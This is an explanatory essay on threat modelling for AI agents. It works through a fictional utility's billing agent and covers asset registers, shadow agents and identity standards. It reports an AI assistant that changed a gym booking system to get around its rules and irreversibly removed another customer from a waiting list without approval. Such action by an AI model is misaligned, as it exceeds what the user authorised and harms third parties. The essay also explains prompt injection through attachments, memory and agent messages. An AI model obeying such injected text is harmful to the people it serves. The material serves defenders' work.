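# Threat modelling for AI agents from the defender's side: assets, identity, representation and ownership

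## What is a threat model, and what changes when the system is an AI agent?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, what could harm it, and what the people responsible for it will do about that harm. Microsoft documented its first threat modelling method in 1999, and the US government now publishes guidance for utilities that want to create their own threat models. These methods were developed for programs whose every step a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over a sequence of steps that nobody has written beforehand.

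A small case helps with the vocabulary. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026) uses a fictional utility, Anywhere Gas and Electric, whose roughly 500,000 customers include many who look up their accounts and pay their bills on its website. An asset is anything whose loss, misuse or corruption would harm someone the defender must protect: here the website, the payment records, the customers' money and their personal details. (The Department of Energy defines assets more narrowly, as what an organisation needs to carry out its mission. A customer's privacy matters even where the mission does not depend on it.)

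A threat is something that could go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which set out Microsoft's original method, counts any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that would have an undesirable effect on the system. A programming mistake that corrupts the payment records and a criminal attack that floods the payment page with traffic until it stops responding are therefore both threats. A vulnerability is the characteristic that lets the threat happen, such as a server accepting unlimited requests from one source. NIST, the US standards institute, defines risk as a combination of the size of the harm and its likelihood. The Department of Energy suggests that an outage of the payment page might cost $20 million in revenue, but assessing the risk also requires an estimate of how often such an outage is likely.

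Security engineers classify harm by which property an asset loses. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the asset, integrity means that it is authentic, accurate and complete, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or system components that deserve different degrees of trust. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, drew such boundaries wherever the two sides have different privilege levels. The utility has one between the customer's browser, which it does not control, and its own server.

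Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modelling process at Microsoft, later reduced the work to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends their wording almost word by word. "What are we working on?" calls for a picture of the system. Teams that ask what they are building instead tend to include every finished part, and finished parts are hard to change. "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat", which specialists argue about, so that an executive or a new engineer can answer too. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for more than repairs. A team can reduce a risk, transfer it, accept it, or remove its cause, as when a company stops collecting pictures of identity documents that it never uses again. The risk that remains is called residual risk. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the team found what mattered and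 whether the work was worth the time.

### Three places to start

A team can look for what might go wrong by starting from the attacker, from a diagram of the system or from the assets. Shostack concluded in 2008 that each approach involves trade-offs and none is best.

Starting from the attacker means listing who might want to do harm and estimating their resources, skills and motives. The Department of Energy encourages utilities to "think like a hacker" when they do this. Shostack had given Microsoft's engineers similar advice and found that it meant nothing to many of them; he compared it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. It is also hard to estimate these things for a product that runs in thousands of places, each with different enemies.

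Starting from the diagram suits engineers better, because they know their own system. Microsoft's version has four kinds of element (outside parties, running code, stored data and the flows between them) plus the trust boundaries, and a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. The team then checks each element against the kinds of threat that tend to affect it. These come from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat introduced by Kohnfelder and Garg, and Microsoft pairs each kind with the property it violates. The properties include authentication, the check that a party is who it claims to be, and authorisation, the decision about what that party may do.

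| STRIDE category | What happens | Property lost | On the payment website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone makes a false claim of identity | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's password |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity | An intruder alters the balance on an account |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and then denies it | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | A clerk denies issuing a refund, and no log settles it |
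| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | One customer sees another's bill |
| Denial of service | Someone overloads or crashes the system | Availability | A flood of traffic stops all payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorisation | A customer acquires an administrator's powers |

OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation), a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the assets. *Introduction to the OCTAVE Approach* (Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues, 2003) describes three phases: building a threat profile for each critical asset, looking for weaknesses in the computers and networks that lead to it, and choosing protections. Business and IT staff do this together, without relying on outside experts to lead.

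A threat profile records who or what could harm each asset, through what access and with what result. In the Software Engineering Institute's *OCTAVE-S V1.0* (2003), the edition for small organisations, the team picks at most five critical assets and describes each threat by five properties. The asset is the thing of value, and access is the route to it, over a network or in person. The actor is whoever or whatever may violate the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Motive is whether the act is deliberate or accidental. The outcome is the disclosure, modification, destruction, loss or interruption that immediately results. One entry for the utility might record that a former contractor (actor) could deliberately (motive) use a forgotten network account (access) to change (outcome) the payment records (asset). Access and motive apply only to human actors. Every other source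 of harm counts as either a system problem, such as a software defect or virus, or an "other problem", such as a flood or power cut.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, argues for starting from assets rather than known attacks when a system contains AI. A team that starts from known attacks must review its whole product again for each new attack and see inside every part, including models and datasets bought from other companies. A team that starts from assets records once how each weakness could affect them, states its assumptions about the bought parts, and checks new attacks against that record. The argument is persuasive for a field where new attacks appear so often, but it rests on one worked example, a company system that retrieves documents for a language model, and the hours saved were not measured.

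### One request, step by step

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, covers 116 papers and divides an agent into six components: the model, a planning module, memory, tools, an interface to other agents, and the software that connects them. A defender needs a slightly different list, because instructions and credentials are things that someone can alter or steal:

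- The model reads text and produces text, including requests to use tools. It often runs on the computers of its provider, the company that supplies it.
- The instructions are standing text in which the owner describes the agent's job. The owner is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, controls its permissions and answers for it; Chu uses the word "operator".
- Memory holds notes that the agent's software keeps from one step or one conversation to the next.
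- Tools are functions that the agent can call, such as a database search, a payment or an e-mail.
- Credentials are the keys, tokens or certificates that other systems accept as proof of identity or permission.
- Other agents may receive work from this one or send work to it, and they may belong to somebody else.

Suppose Anywhere Gas and Electric adds an agent to its website to handle billing questions. A customer writes that she has paid her March bill twice, and attaches a bank statement. Ordinary code around the model gathers the utility's instructions, any notes in memory about this customer, a list of tools, her message and the text of the attachment, and sends it all to the model. The model outputs a request to use one of those tools, the billing database, to look up an account. The code runs that search with the agent's credential, adds the result to the text and sends everything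 to the model again. This time the model outputs a refund request, which the code sends to a second agent at the company that processes the utility's card payments. That agent sends back a confirmation, the code saves a note to memory, and the customer gets her answer.

That short exchange crosses trust boundaries between the customer and the utility, the utility and the model's provider, the agent and the billing database, and the utility and the payment processor. The note in memory adds a less obvious boundary, because text from the customer may enter a later conversation as if the utility had written it.

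Four things about this path differ from the old website. The most basic difference is that instructions and data arrive as the same text. On an ordinary website, a programmer can make the database treat whatever a customer types as a value to store or search for, never as a command. The billing agent's model receives the utility's instructions and the customer's bank statement in one sequence of words. If the statement contains a sentence that tells the agent to do something else, the agent may do it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text comes from a document, a web page or a tool's reply rather than from the person giving the agent its task.

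Chu attributes the indirect form to tools usually returning results to the model without marking how far to trust them. In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should take priority, followed by the owner's, then the user's, and finally material from the surrounding environment. Without those markings, the agent can end up following instructions from the least trustworthy source. Chu found the same cause behind every attack in the survey that worked through an agent's tools.

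The agent also acts on borrowed authority. When it requests an account from the billing database, the database authenticates the agent's credential, checks that the agent may read accounts, and returns the record. Both checks can succeed even though the customer who prompted the request has no right to that account. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority on their behalf. The problem is old, and Kohnfelder and Garg described it in servers that carried out privileged operations for unauthorised users because the programmer had left out the step that limits a server to its client's own rights. Such a server could misuse only the operations its programmer had built in, but an agent can combine its tools in sequences nobody planned, so it is harder to list in advance how someone could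 misuse its authority.

An agent's behaviour can also vary between runs. The software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly by chance from the likely ones, so two identical requests can lead to different tool calls. One successful test is therefore much weaker evidence than it is for ordinary code. If the billing agent issued a wrong refund in one run out of 200, and the runs were independent, it would pass a set of 20 tests about 90% of the time, and the utility would need roughly 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At 1,000 requests a day, the same agent would make about five wrong refunds daily. Records of past incidents also lose some of their value. OCTAVE includes a record of how many times each threat has occurred in how many years, but that history may be a poor guide to an agent whose model the provider replaced last month.

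Finally, the agent may call other agents. The utility's agent sends the payment processor's agent a message that is also text, so an instruction hidden in the customer's attachment could be passed on in it. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, warns that one corrupted agent can corrupt its collaborators through normal messages. Even without an attacker, the processor's agent may know only that the utility's agent requested a refund. It can tell whether a customer asked for the refund, and which customer, only if the utility's agent included that information.

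### Do agents need new methods?

Schneider, a security consultant, makes the best case for new methods with an example. A reviewer applies STRIDE to a company's AI assistant one component at a time. Each component passes, because access to the mailbox requires authentication, the document search filters what it retrieves, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and every tool checks permissions. Text from an outside e-mail can still influence what the assistant retrieves, then what it plans, then which tools it uses, until private data leaves the company, even though every step works as designed. Schneider cites EchoLeak as a real case, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim.

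Chu adds that hostile text can enter an agent's memory in one conversation and take effect weeks later in another. The write and the read each look ordinary, and no single session holds the evidence of both. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviewed six older methods, including STRIDE and OCTAVE, and judged that none deals adequately with unpredictable behaviour, goals that drift from their purpose or agents that collude. Huang proposes a new framework, MAESTRO, which sorts threats by seven layers of technology.

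On the other side, Hale (2026) argues in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* that practitioners need only reframe what they already know, while giving agents their own identities, controls and accountability. The older literature offers a better argument for this view. Shostack's four questions do not depend on any technology; he applies them to crossing a busy street. Kohnfelder and Garg already described attacks in which "one minor break-in leads to another", and under elevation of privilege they listed untrusted data that a trusted program runs as code, which is close to prompt injection in structure. Even Schneider presents his method as an addition to traditional modelling, and he concedes that STRIDE exposes an EchoLeak-style failure when the reviewer applies it to the whole attack path.

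That concession settles much of the dispute. The six categories still apply. The practice of checking components one at a time fails, but it was never part of the 1999 list. Shostack described that practice in 2008 as a technique to guide non-experts. He did not claim that it applied everywhere, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

Chu makes a stronger claim and offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu defines the layers so that they have nothing observable in common, and assumes that each control looks at only one layer, which Chu considers true of most controls in use. But prompt injection fits this definition poorly, because the same sentence appears in a tool's reply and then in the text the model reads. The proof therefore gives good reason to place protections at several points, but it is a weak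 reason to discard older methods.

Huang argues from a comparison of what the frameworks contain, and Schneider argues mostly from his own reviews of clients' systems. Neither camp bases its case on a trial comparing the threats missed by a team using an old method with those missed by a team using a new one. Shostack claimed only that Microsoft's approach was useful, not that it was right.

On the present evidence, a defender can keep the four questions, the STRIDE categories and the asset-based profile, but should change how they are applied. The defender needs to drop OCTAVE's rule that access applies only to human actors, because an agent with a working credential reaches assets over a network much as an employee does. Listing the agent under "system problems" would leave out what it can reach, which is the most important fact about it. The profile's motive field can stay blank. The team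 should also follow whole requests across the diagram, as Schneider recommends, but only a few of them, because an agent with a dozen tools has more possible paths than any team could trace. Shostack also cautions that as analysts widen their view, a smaller share of their findings can be acted on.

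## What must be protected when agents act?

A threat profile records what could harm each asset, so a defender first needs a list of assets, called the asset register. For an ordinary website, a team can copy much of the register from purchasing records and network diagrams. Listing assets is harder for agents, partly because some never went through purchasing, and partly because an agent can endanger things that no purchasing record mentions, such as a customer's permission to look at her account or the time of the employee who checks refunds.

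To build the register, the team finds the agents and lists what each one can read, change, spend and say. For each asset, the team then records whose interest it serves and which of its properties matters, and finally ranks the results.

### Finding the agents

Employees often create agents without anyone deciding to buy one. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, gives examples: plugins, no-code workflows, features someone switches on in software the company already uses, and quick internal scripts that gain access to several systems. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) warns that AI built into existing products makes it hard to keep an inventory current.

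Each method of finding agents misses something. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares methods for finding them on work computers. An inventory of installed software misses any agent that has no installer, and cannot show whether anyone uses the tools it does list. Microsoft's Defender also checks for running agent processes, but the version that company administrators see covers only a list of named agents on enrolled devices. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled job that reads activity records, looks up the source of each one in the register, and opens a new entry for any source not listed there. An administrator then has to assign that entry an owner and a risk level. The job can find only agents that send activity records to a system it can read.

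The team also has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft counts each "combination of a user, a device, and an agent type" as one agent, so 40 employees who each run the same assistant on a laptop have 40 agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that a single configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. A workable approach is to give each configured deployment one register entry and one owner, and to use the logs to tell instances apart.

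### How many agents do organisations miss?

Non-human identities (NHIs), the accounts and credentials that software uses, are often said to outnumber people by 144 to 1. Otsuka and colleagues cite this ratio as a sign that identity systems have failed. It comes from Entro Security, which sells protection for machine accounts. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) reports that Entro's researchers analysed more than 27 million NHIs in the first half of 2025, all belonging to Entro's customers. AI agents hold only some of these identities. Entro could count only the accounts it could see, so the ratio doesn't show how many are missing from inventories.

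Part of the growth in that ratio may come from a fall in the number of human identities. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives a ratio of 92 to 1 for the first half of 2024, which makes the rise about 56%. Cabra puts the growth in the number of machine identities at 44%. If both figures describe the same companies, the number of human identities must have fallen by about 8%.

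Other ratios come from surveys. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity leaders, puts the ratio at 109 to 1, and the company gives 82 to 1 for the year before. AlgeriaTech's *The Credential Explosion No One Planned For* traces the 82 to a 2025 survey of 2,600 decision-makers by the security company CyberArk. It would be a mistake to read these numbers as a trend, because in the same year one company counted 144 and another company's survey produced 82.

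Surveys specifically about agents are more relevant. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and 82% reported discovering previously unknown agents in the past year, half of them more than once. The press release says that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, which is a different claim, since a company with good search tools will discover more of them. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. I find the overlap with a less prominent figure more informative. Since 68% claimed strong visibility of their agents, at least half of all respondents must have both claimed this and found an agent they did not know about.

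The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a separate survey commissioned by the identity company Strata, found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of agents, 32% kept one that lagged behind, and 8% had none. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were.

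All of these figures are shares of organisations. The nearest figure for the share of agents that a typical organisation misses comes from a survey of 200 security chiefs by the firm Nokod, reported in *Shadow AI Agents* (Bowling, 2026). The chiefs estimated that their teams can track 44% of staff-built AI apps, agents and automations. That would leave 56% untracked, but the chiefs were estimating a total that includes things they cannot see, and "automations" covers much more than agents. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) repeats an industry figure that 47.1% of deployed agents lack active monitoring, which is a different problem, because a company can list an agent and still not monitor it.

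It seems safe to assume that a large company has agents missing from its register, but none of these percentages is good enough to copy into a threat model. A company can make its own estimate by searching twice with unrelated methods. If a search of running processes finds 30 agents, a review of permission grants finds 20, and 12 appear in both, the standard estimate of the total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50. The two searches found 38 different agents, so there are about 12 more that neither search found. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same kinds of agent, which is likely.

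### Filling in the register

Some fields in an agent register describe the agent itself. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a register should show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The Cloud Security Alliance adds which systems each agent can access, which credentials it holds and who approved it.

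The team then lists what the agent can do. The billing agent at Anywhere Gas and Electric, the fictional utility, can read account records and anything a customer attaches, change its own notes about customers, and spend the utility's money on refunds and fees to the model's provider. It can also make statements to customers, who may rely on them, and to the payment processor's agent, which may act on them. The team should base this list on the agent's actual permissions, not its job description. Cabra reports that nearly 9% of the machine identities on Amazon's cloud had more access than they used, and 5.5% had full administrator rights.

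These assets need authenticity and accountability as well as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Authenticity means that a thing is what it is presented as, or comes from its stated source. NIST treats it as part of integrity, but the register should list the two separately, because a record that nobody has altered may have been false from the start. Accountability means that someone can trace an action to a person who answers for it.

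| Asset class | Example for the billing agent | Whose interest it serves | Property most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The name under which the database recognises the agent | Everyone who deals with it | Authenticity |
| Ownership record | The entry naming who answers for the agent | The utility, and anyone the agent harms | Integrity, accountability |
| Delegated authority | A customer's permission to look at her account | The customer | Authenticity, integrity |
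| Credentials | The key to the billing database | The utility and its customers | Confidentiality |
| Instructions and goals | The rules for granting refunds | The utility and the customer asking | Integrity |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Customers | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Data | Bills and bank statements | Customers | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Tools | The account search and the refund request | The utility | Integrity, availability |
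| Money and physical effects | Refunds, or a gas shut-off if the agent could order one | Customers and the utility | Integrity, availability |
| Logs | The record of who requested each refund | Whoever must settle a dispute | Accountability, integrity |
| Human attention | The hours of staff who approve refunds | Staff and waiting customers | Availability |
| Interests of outsiders | The privacy of a landlord named in a bank statement | The landlord | Varies; here confidentiality |

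An ownership record can become inaccurate without an attack. Cabra found that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, while the median employee stays in a job for 3.9 years, so the person originally recorded as the owner may have left.

Delegated authority is separate from the credential used to exercise it, which is why an agent can become a confused deputy. For example, a billing agent's key can open every account in the database, even though the customer who wrote in gave permission for only one.

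Human attention belongs in the register because companies rely heavily on it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 69% of organisations wanted a person to approve access to sensitive data and 62% wanted one to approve financial transactions. If a tenth of the billing agent's 1,000 daily requests are refunds and each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer would spend five hours a day on them. An attacker or a badly configured agent could fill the rest of the reviewer's day by doubling the number of requests. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats reviewers' availability, workload and response time as resources that a system has to schedule.

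### The asset-centric method

A register lists what could be lost, but not which threats are possible. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues provide a method for identifying those threats. They define eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of doing so, and hyperparameters (the settings that shape a model and its training).

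Confidentiality, integrity and availability can be split into nine capabilities that an adversary might gain over an asset. Four are kinds of reading, from inspecting the whole asset down to noticing that a system uses it. Another four are kinds of writing: making any change, making limited changes, influencing the asset through a related one, and contributing, which means adding material without being able to read the rest. The last is withholding the asset. Contributing deserves particular attention with agents because prompt injection requires nothing more. A customer who attaches a bank statement, for example, has this capability over the model's input.

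In the method's first phase, the team lists every (asset, capability) pair that a known weakness could give an adversary. It also records its assumptions about bought parts as pairs, and justifies them by, for example, the supplier's reputation or records of a dataset's origin. Together these pairs form the adversary's footprint. In the second phase, the team describes each attack by the weakest capabilities that would make it possible. An attack is in scope if, for every pair it requires, the footprint contains the same asset with that capability or a stronger one.

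If the utility replaced free text and attachments with a form of fixed choices, customers could no longer contribute text to the model's input, and every attack that relies on their text would drop out of scope. But the comparison pools everyone's capabilities, so it can flag an attack that would need a customer and an administrator to work together. The team should therefore note who could gain each capability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering several adversaries with different access.

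In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) give evidence that people can use an asset-based method. They asked participants to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare platform, and report that the participants found the paper's tool usable. This result doesn't show whether the method finds more threats than other methods.

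The larger problem for agents is the list of assets, whose eight types don't include identities, ownership records or grants of authority. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to a coding agent, they add the environment where it runs commands and the credentials it uses to fetch software packages, neither of which fits any of the eight types.

Sharma and Shah propose an architecture for running agents across an organisation, and their list of protected assets begins where the Intel list stops. It has seven entries:

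- human and organisational authority
- the user's intent and the criteria for success
- the registry of what agents and tools can do, and who provides them
- policies, trust decisions and the evidence behind them
- context, memory, data and credentials
- running state, budgets and effects on the outside world
- audit records

The lists overlap on inputs, data and monitoring. Only Intel's list includes model parameters and training data, which suits a company that builds models. The utility rents its model and can cover those assets with written assumptions about its provider. For the billing agent, authority, budgets and outside effects matter more, so Sharma and Shah's list is the better starting point. It still lacks entries for the agent's own identity, its owner and the interests of outsiders, and it omits human attention, though Sharma and Shah discuss it elsewhere. They acknowledge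 that they have not tested the architecture on a large scale.

### How one false record spreads

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that control over one asset usually brings weaker control over whatever depends on it. They have training data and models in mind, but the same holds for the records that describe an agent:

- Identity record → permissions: the database grants rights according to the name it recognises.
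- Identity record → logs: each entry carries that name.
- Identity record → revocation: staff use the name to find what they must switch off.
- Ownership record → permissions: the named owner approves requests for more access.
- Ownership record → logs: an investigator takes a suspicious entry to the named owner.
- Ownership record → revocation: the named owner can order a shutdown.

Suppose the complaints team at the utility has built its own agent, and someone records that agent's key under the billing agent's name. The database then gives the complaints agent the right to issue refunds. When it issues bad ones, the log attributes them to the billing agent, so staff shut down the wrong agent and the bad refunds continue.

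Shared keys have a similar effect even when nobody records anything false. Two agents on one key get the same permissions, their log entries look alike, and cancelling the key stops both. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Tracing and revocation are weak too. Only 28% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could reliably trace agents' actions in all their systems, and Palo Alto Networks reports in *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) that 37% can revoke an agent's credentials. These figures don't prove that bad records caused the other weaknesses, since a company that neglects one may neglect them all.

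A false record undermines permissions, logs and revocation together only where all three rely on it, so the claim that it undermines everything at once is also a little too strong. If the payment processor refuses any refund above $200, that limit works whatever name the agent uses, and an engineer can disconnect a server without knowing who owns the agent on it. A false ownership record has little effect on the software's own checks. It mostly delays people, which is serious mainly during an incident.

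Plenty of harm can happen even when both records are correct. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes a case that ABC News reported in August 2026. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Without the user's explicit approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The account involves no false identity or mistaken owner. The assistant was working for its real user, and the person harmed was a third party.

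Even with perfect records, the billing agent could do harm in other ways. It could follow an instruction hidden in an attachment, or issue a wrong refund by chance. The register could accurately list permissions that are too broad. A thief could use the agent's key, and the agent's record would still be correct. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks of agents under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Accurate records help mainly with privilege and accountability.

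Even revocation that works perfectly comes too late to prevent some damage. In Sharma and Shah's procedure, cancelling a grant of authority also cancels every grant derived from it, and the system then records which actions had already finished and what exposure remains.

### Ranking the assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from those that are valuable because they protect or lead to other assets. This distinction suggests a simple way to rank assets. A defending team first ranks the assets that are valuable in themselves by how bad their loss would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Each protective asset then takes the rank of the most serious asset it protects. If two tie, the one that more assets depend on goes first. The team can leave the likelihood of each loss until it scores risks.

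For the billing agent, I would rank customers' personal data first and their money second, because a wrong refund can often be recovered but a leaked bank statement cannot be made private again. The database key comes third because it opens every account. The identity and ownership records, which the utility can keep as a single entry, come fourth, and the refund log comes fifth. OCTAVE-S allows only five critical assets, so human attention is left off as the sixth, since the utility can pause refunds when its reviewers fall behind. If it could not pause them, I would rank attention above the log.

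The register should rank each asset by the loss to whoever would bear it, so it needs a column for whose interest the asset serves. The usual advice, which NIST's draft follows, is to rank assets by their importance to the organisation. For agents, this puts assets that matter mainly to outsiders at the bottom. If the billing agent could order a gas shut-off, one mistaken order would cost the utility almost nothing but leave a household without heating in January.

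## What identifies an agent, and what does that prove?

The billing agent has a single identity record, but no single credential can establish everything that different parties want to know about it. The payment processor wants to know that a request came from Anywhere Gas and Electric. An engineer investigating a wrong refund wants to know which model produced it, and a customer wants to know whether the agent had her permission.

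Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity. Much of the evidence for them relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Editing the file changes its hash.

| What someone identifies | Usual evidence | How long it lasts | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A model card (the developer's published description) or a hash of the model's parameters | Until someone retrains the model | That this model is the one now running |
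| The configured agent: its instructions, persona and tools | An agent card (the owner's published description) or a hash of the instructions | A session or task | That the agent will follow its instructions |
| The running process | A short-lived certificate | Often an hour or less | Which model and instructions the process uses, or what it will do next |
| The delegated grant | A token that traces permission back to a person or organisation | As long as the grant | Who gave the original permission, once several agents have passed the work on |

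An agent set up for one job can sensibly last for a session or task, but the billing agent's configuration might stay the same for months. Unlike the other three, the grant records what someone has permitted, and any model, agent or process can hold one.

The evidence about the model is the weakest for a company like the utility. The utility rents its model, so it never holds the parameters and cannot hash them. It has to rely on the provider to say which model answered.

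### How a running process gets a certificate

The evidence for a running process's identity is much better. A certificate is a signed statement that links a name to a public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can make signatures, which anyone can then check with the public key. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving such certificates to software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it.

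SPIRE avoids an old problem. If a program needs a password to obtain its credential, someone has to store the password, and a thief can copy it. SPIRE instead checks facts that the machine or the cloud company can confirm. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps for a program on Amazon's cloud, and for the billing agent they would go like this:

1. An administrator registers the agent with a central SPIRE server, giving the name it should receive and the properties its process must have, such as the user account it runs under.
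2. A helper program starts on the machine where the billing agent will run. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent, but it contains no language model.)
3. The helper sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server asks Amazon whether it is valid.
4. The server gives the helper its own certificate and a list of the names it may hand out on that machine. The helper obtains certificates for those names and stores them.
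5. The billing agent's process asks the helper for a certificate, without presenting a password.
6. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registration.
7. If they match, the helper hands over the certificate.

An older edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives certificates a default lifetime of one hour. Two programs with certificates can open an encrypted connection in which each proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production alongside related standards.

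The certificate proves that a process with the registered properties is running on a registered machine. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies infrastructure, not the model. Suppose someone edits the billing agent's instructions so that it approves every refund. The process still runs under the same account on the same machine, so it gets the same certificate. The complaints team's agent would also get that certificate if it ran on that machine under the same account and the registration listed no other properties. Registering a hash of the packaged software would distinguish the two agents, and would also detect the edit if the instructions were part of the package.

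The encrypted connection also covers only one hop. If the billing agent's request passes through a gateway, the system behind the gateway receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would have the agent sign each request so that the signature can identify it beyond the first hop. When Otsuka and colleagues examined that draft, its security considerations section was still marked "TODO".

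### How an outside service recognises an agent

The payment processor cannot access the utility's SPIRE server, so its agent needs another way to recognise the billing agent. One option is an agent card under A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says that Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and that more than 150 organisations support it. Version 1.0.0 came out on 12 March 2026, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*.

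An agent card is a small file at a fixed address on the owner's website. It must give the agent's name, version, skills and network addresses, among other things. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the provider's name and a signature as optional. The file's name changed from agent.json to agent-card.json in July 2025, so a search based on an old guide will miss cards that use the new name.

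To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the receiving software arranges the card in the same way, fetches the public key from an address given with the signature, and verifies the result. Any later change to the card's contents makes the signature invalid. However, a forger can write a card in the utility's name, sign it with their own key and give that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The receiver therefore also needs a policy on which signers to trust, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises. Even a real card is only the owner's own description, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no outside party confirms the model or how the agent behaves.

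Defenders cannot yet rely on agent cards being signed. Lumar's *A2A agent card* treats unsigned cards as acceptable under version 1.0.0. It finds adoption inside platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google but identifies no publisher on the open web, although specification.website hosts a card as a worked example.

Agents also visit ordinary websites that don't use A2A. These sites usually recognise automated visitors by a label in the request, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which can be hard to tie to one customer of a cloud company. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes signed requests instead. Cloudflare and Google employees wrote it, and it is now a document of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group. The version of 1 September 2026 is still a draft.

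The agent's owner publishes a public key at a web address. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the name of the site it is visiting, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and includes the key's address. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then log, limit or block the key's address much as it would a network address, without any earlier arrangement with the owner. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a standard way for owners to state an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.

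A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If the agent signs only the site's name, anyone who copies the signature can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. The agent can limit reuse further by also signing the page and the type of request. If the contents matter, such as the amount of a refund, it must also sign a hash of them.

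### Where recognition fails

All these methods assume that each agent has its own key, but many companies let several agents share one. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures for shared keys (45.6%) and separate agent identities (21.9%) from a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents.

Sources disagree about the survey's sample, despite the decimal places in the reported percentages. Gravitee's press release describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 500 of them in the United States and 250 in Britain, at firms with at least 250 employees. Claw Times puts the sample at 919 executives and practitioners. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own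 Identity*, gives a figure of over 900 and credits a different company, AGAT Software.

In The Nexus Guard's wording, 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys when agents authenticate *to each other*. That looks like a separate question from whether a company treats agents as independent identities, so a company could do both or neither. Otsuka and colleagues present the 45.6% as part of the 78.1% that do not treat agents as independent identities, which this wording does not support.

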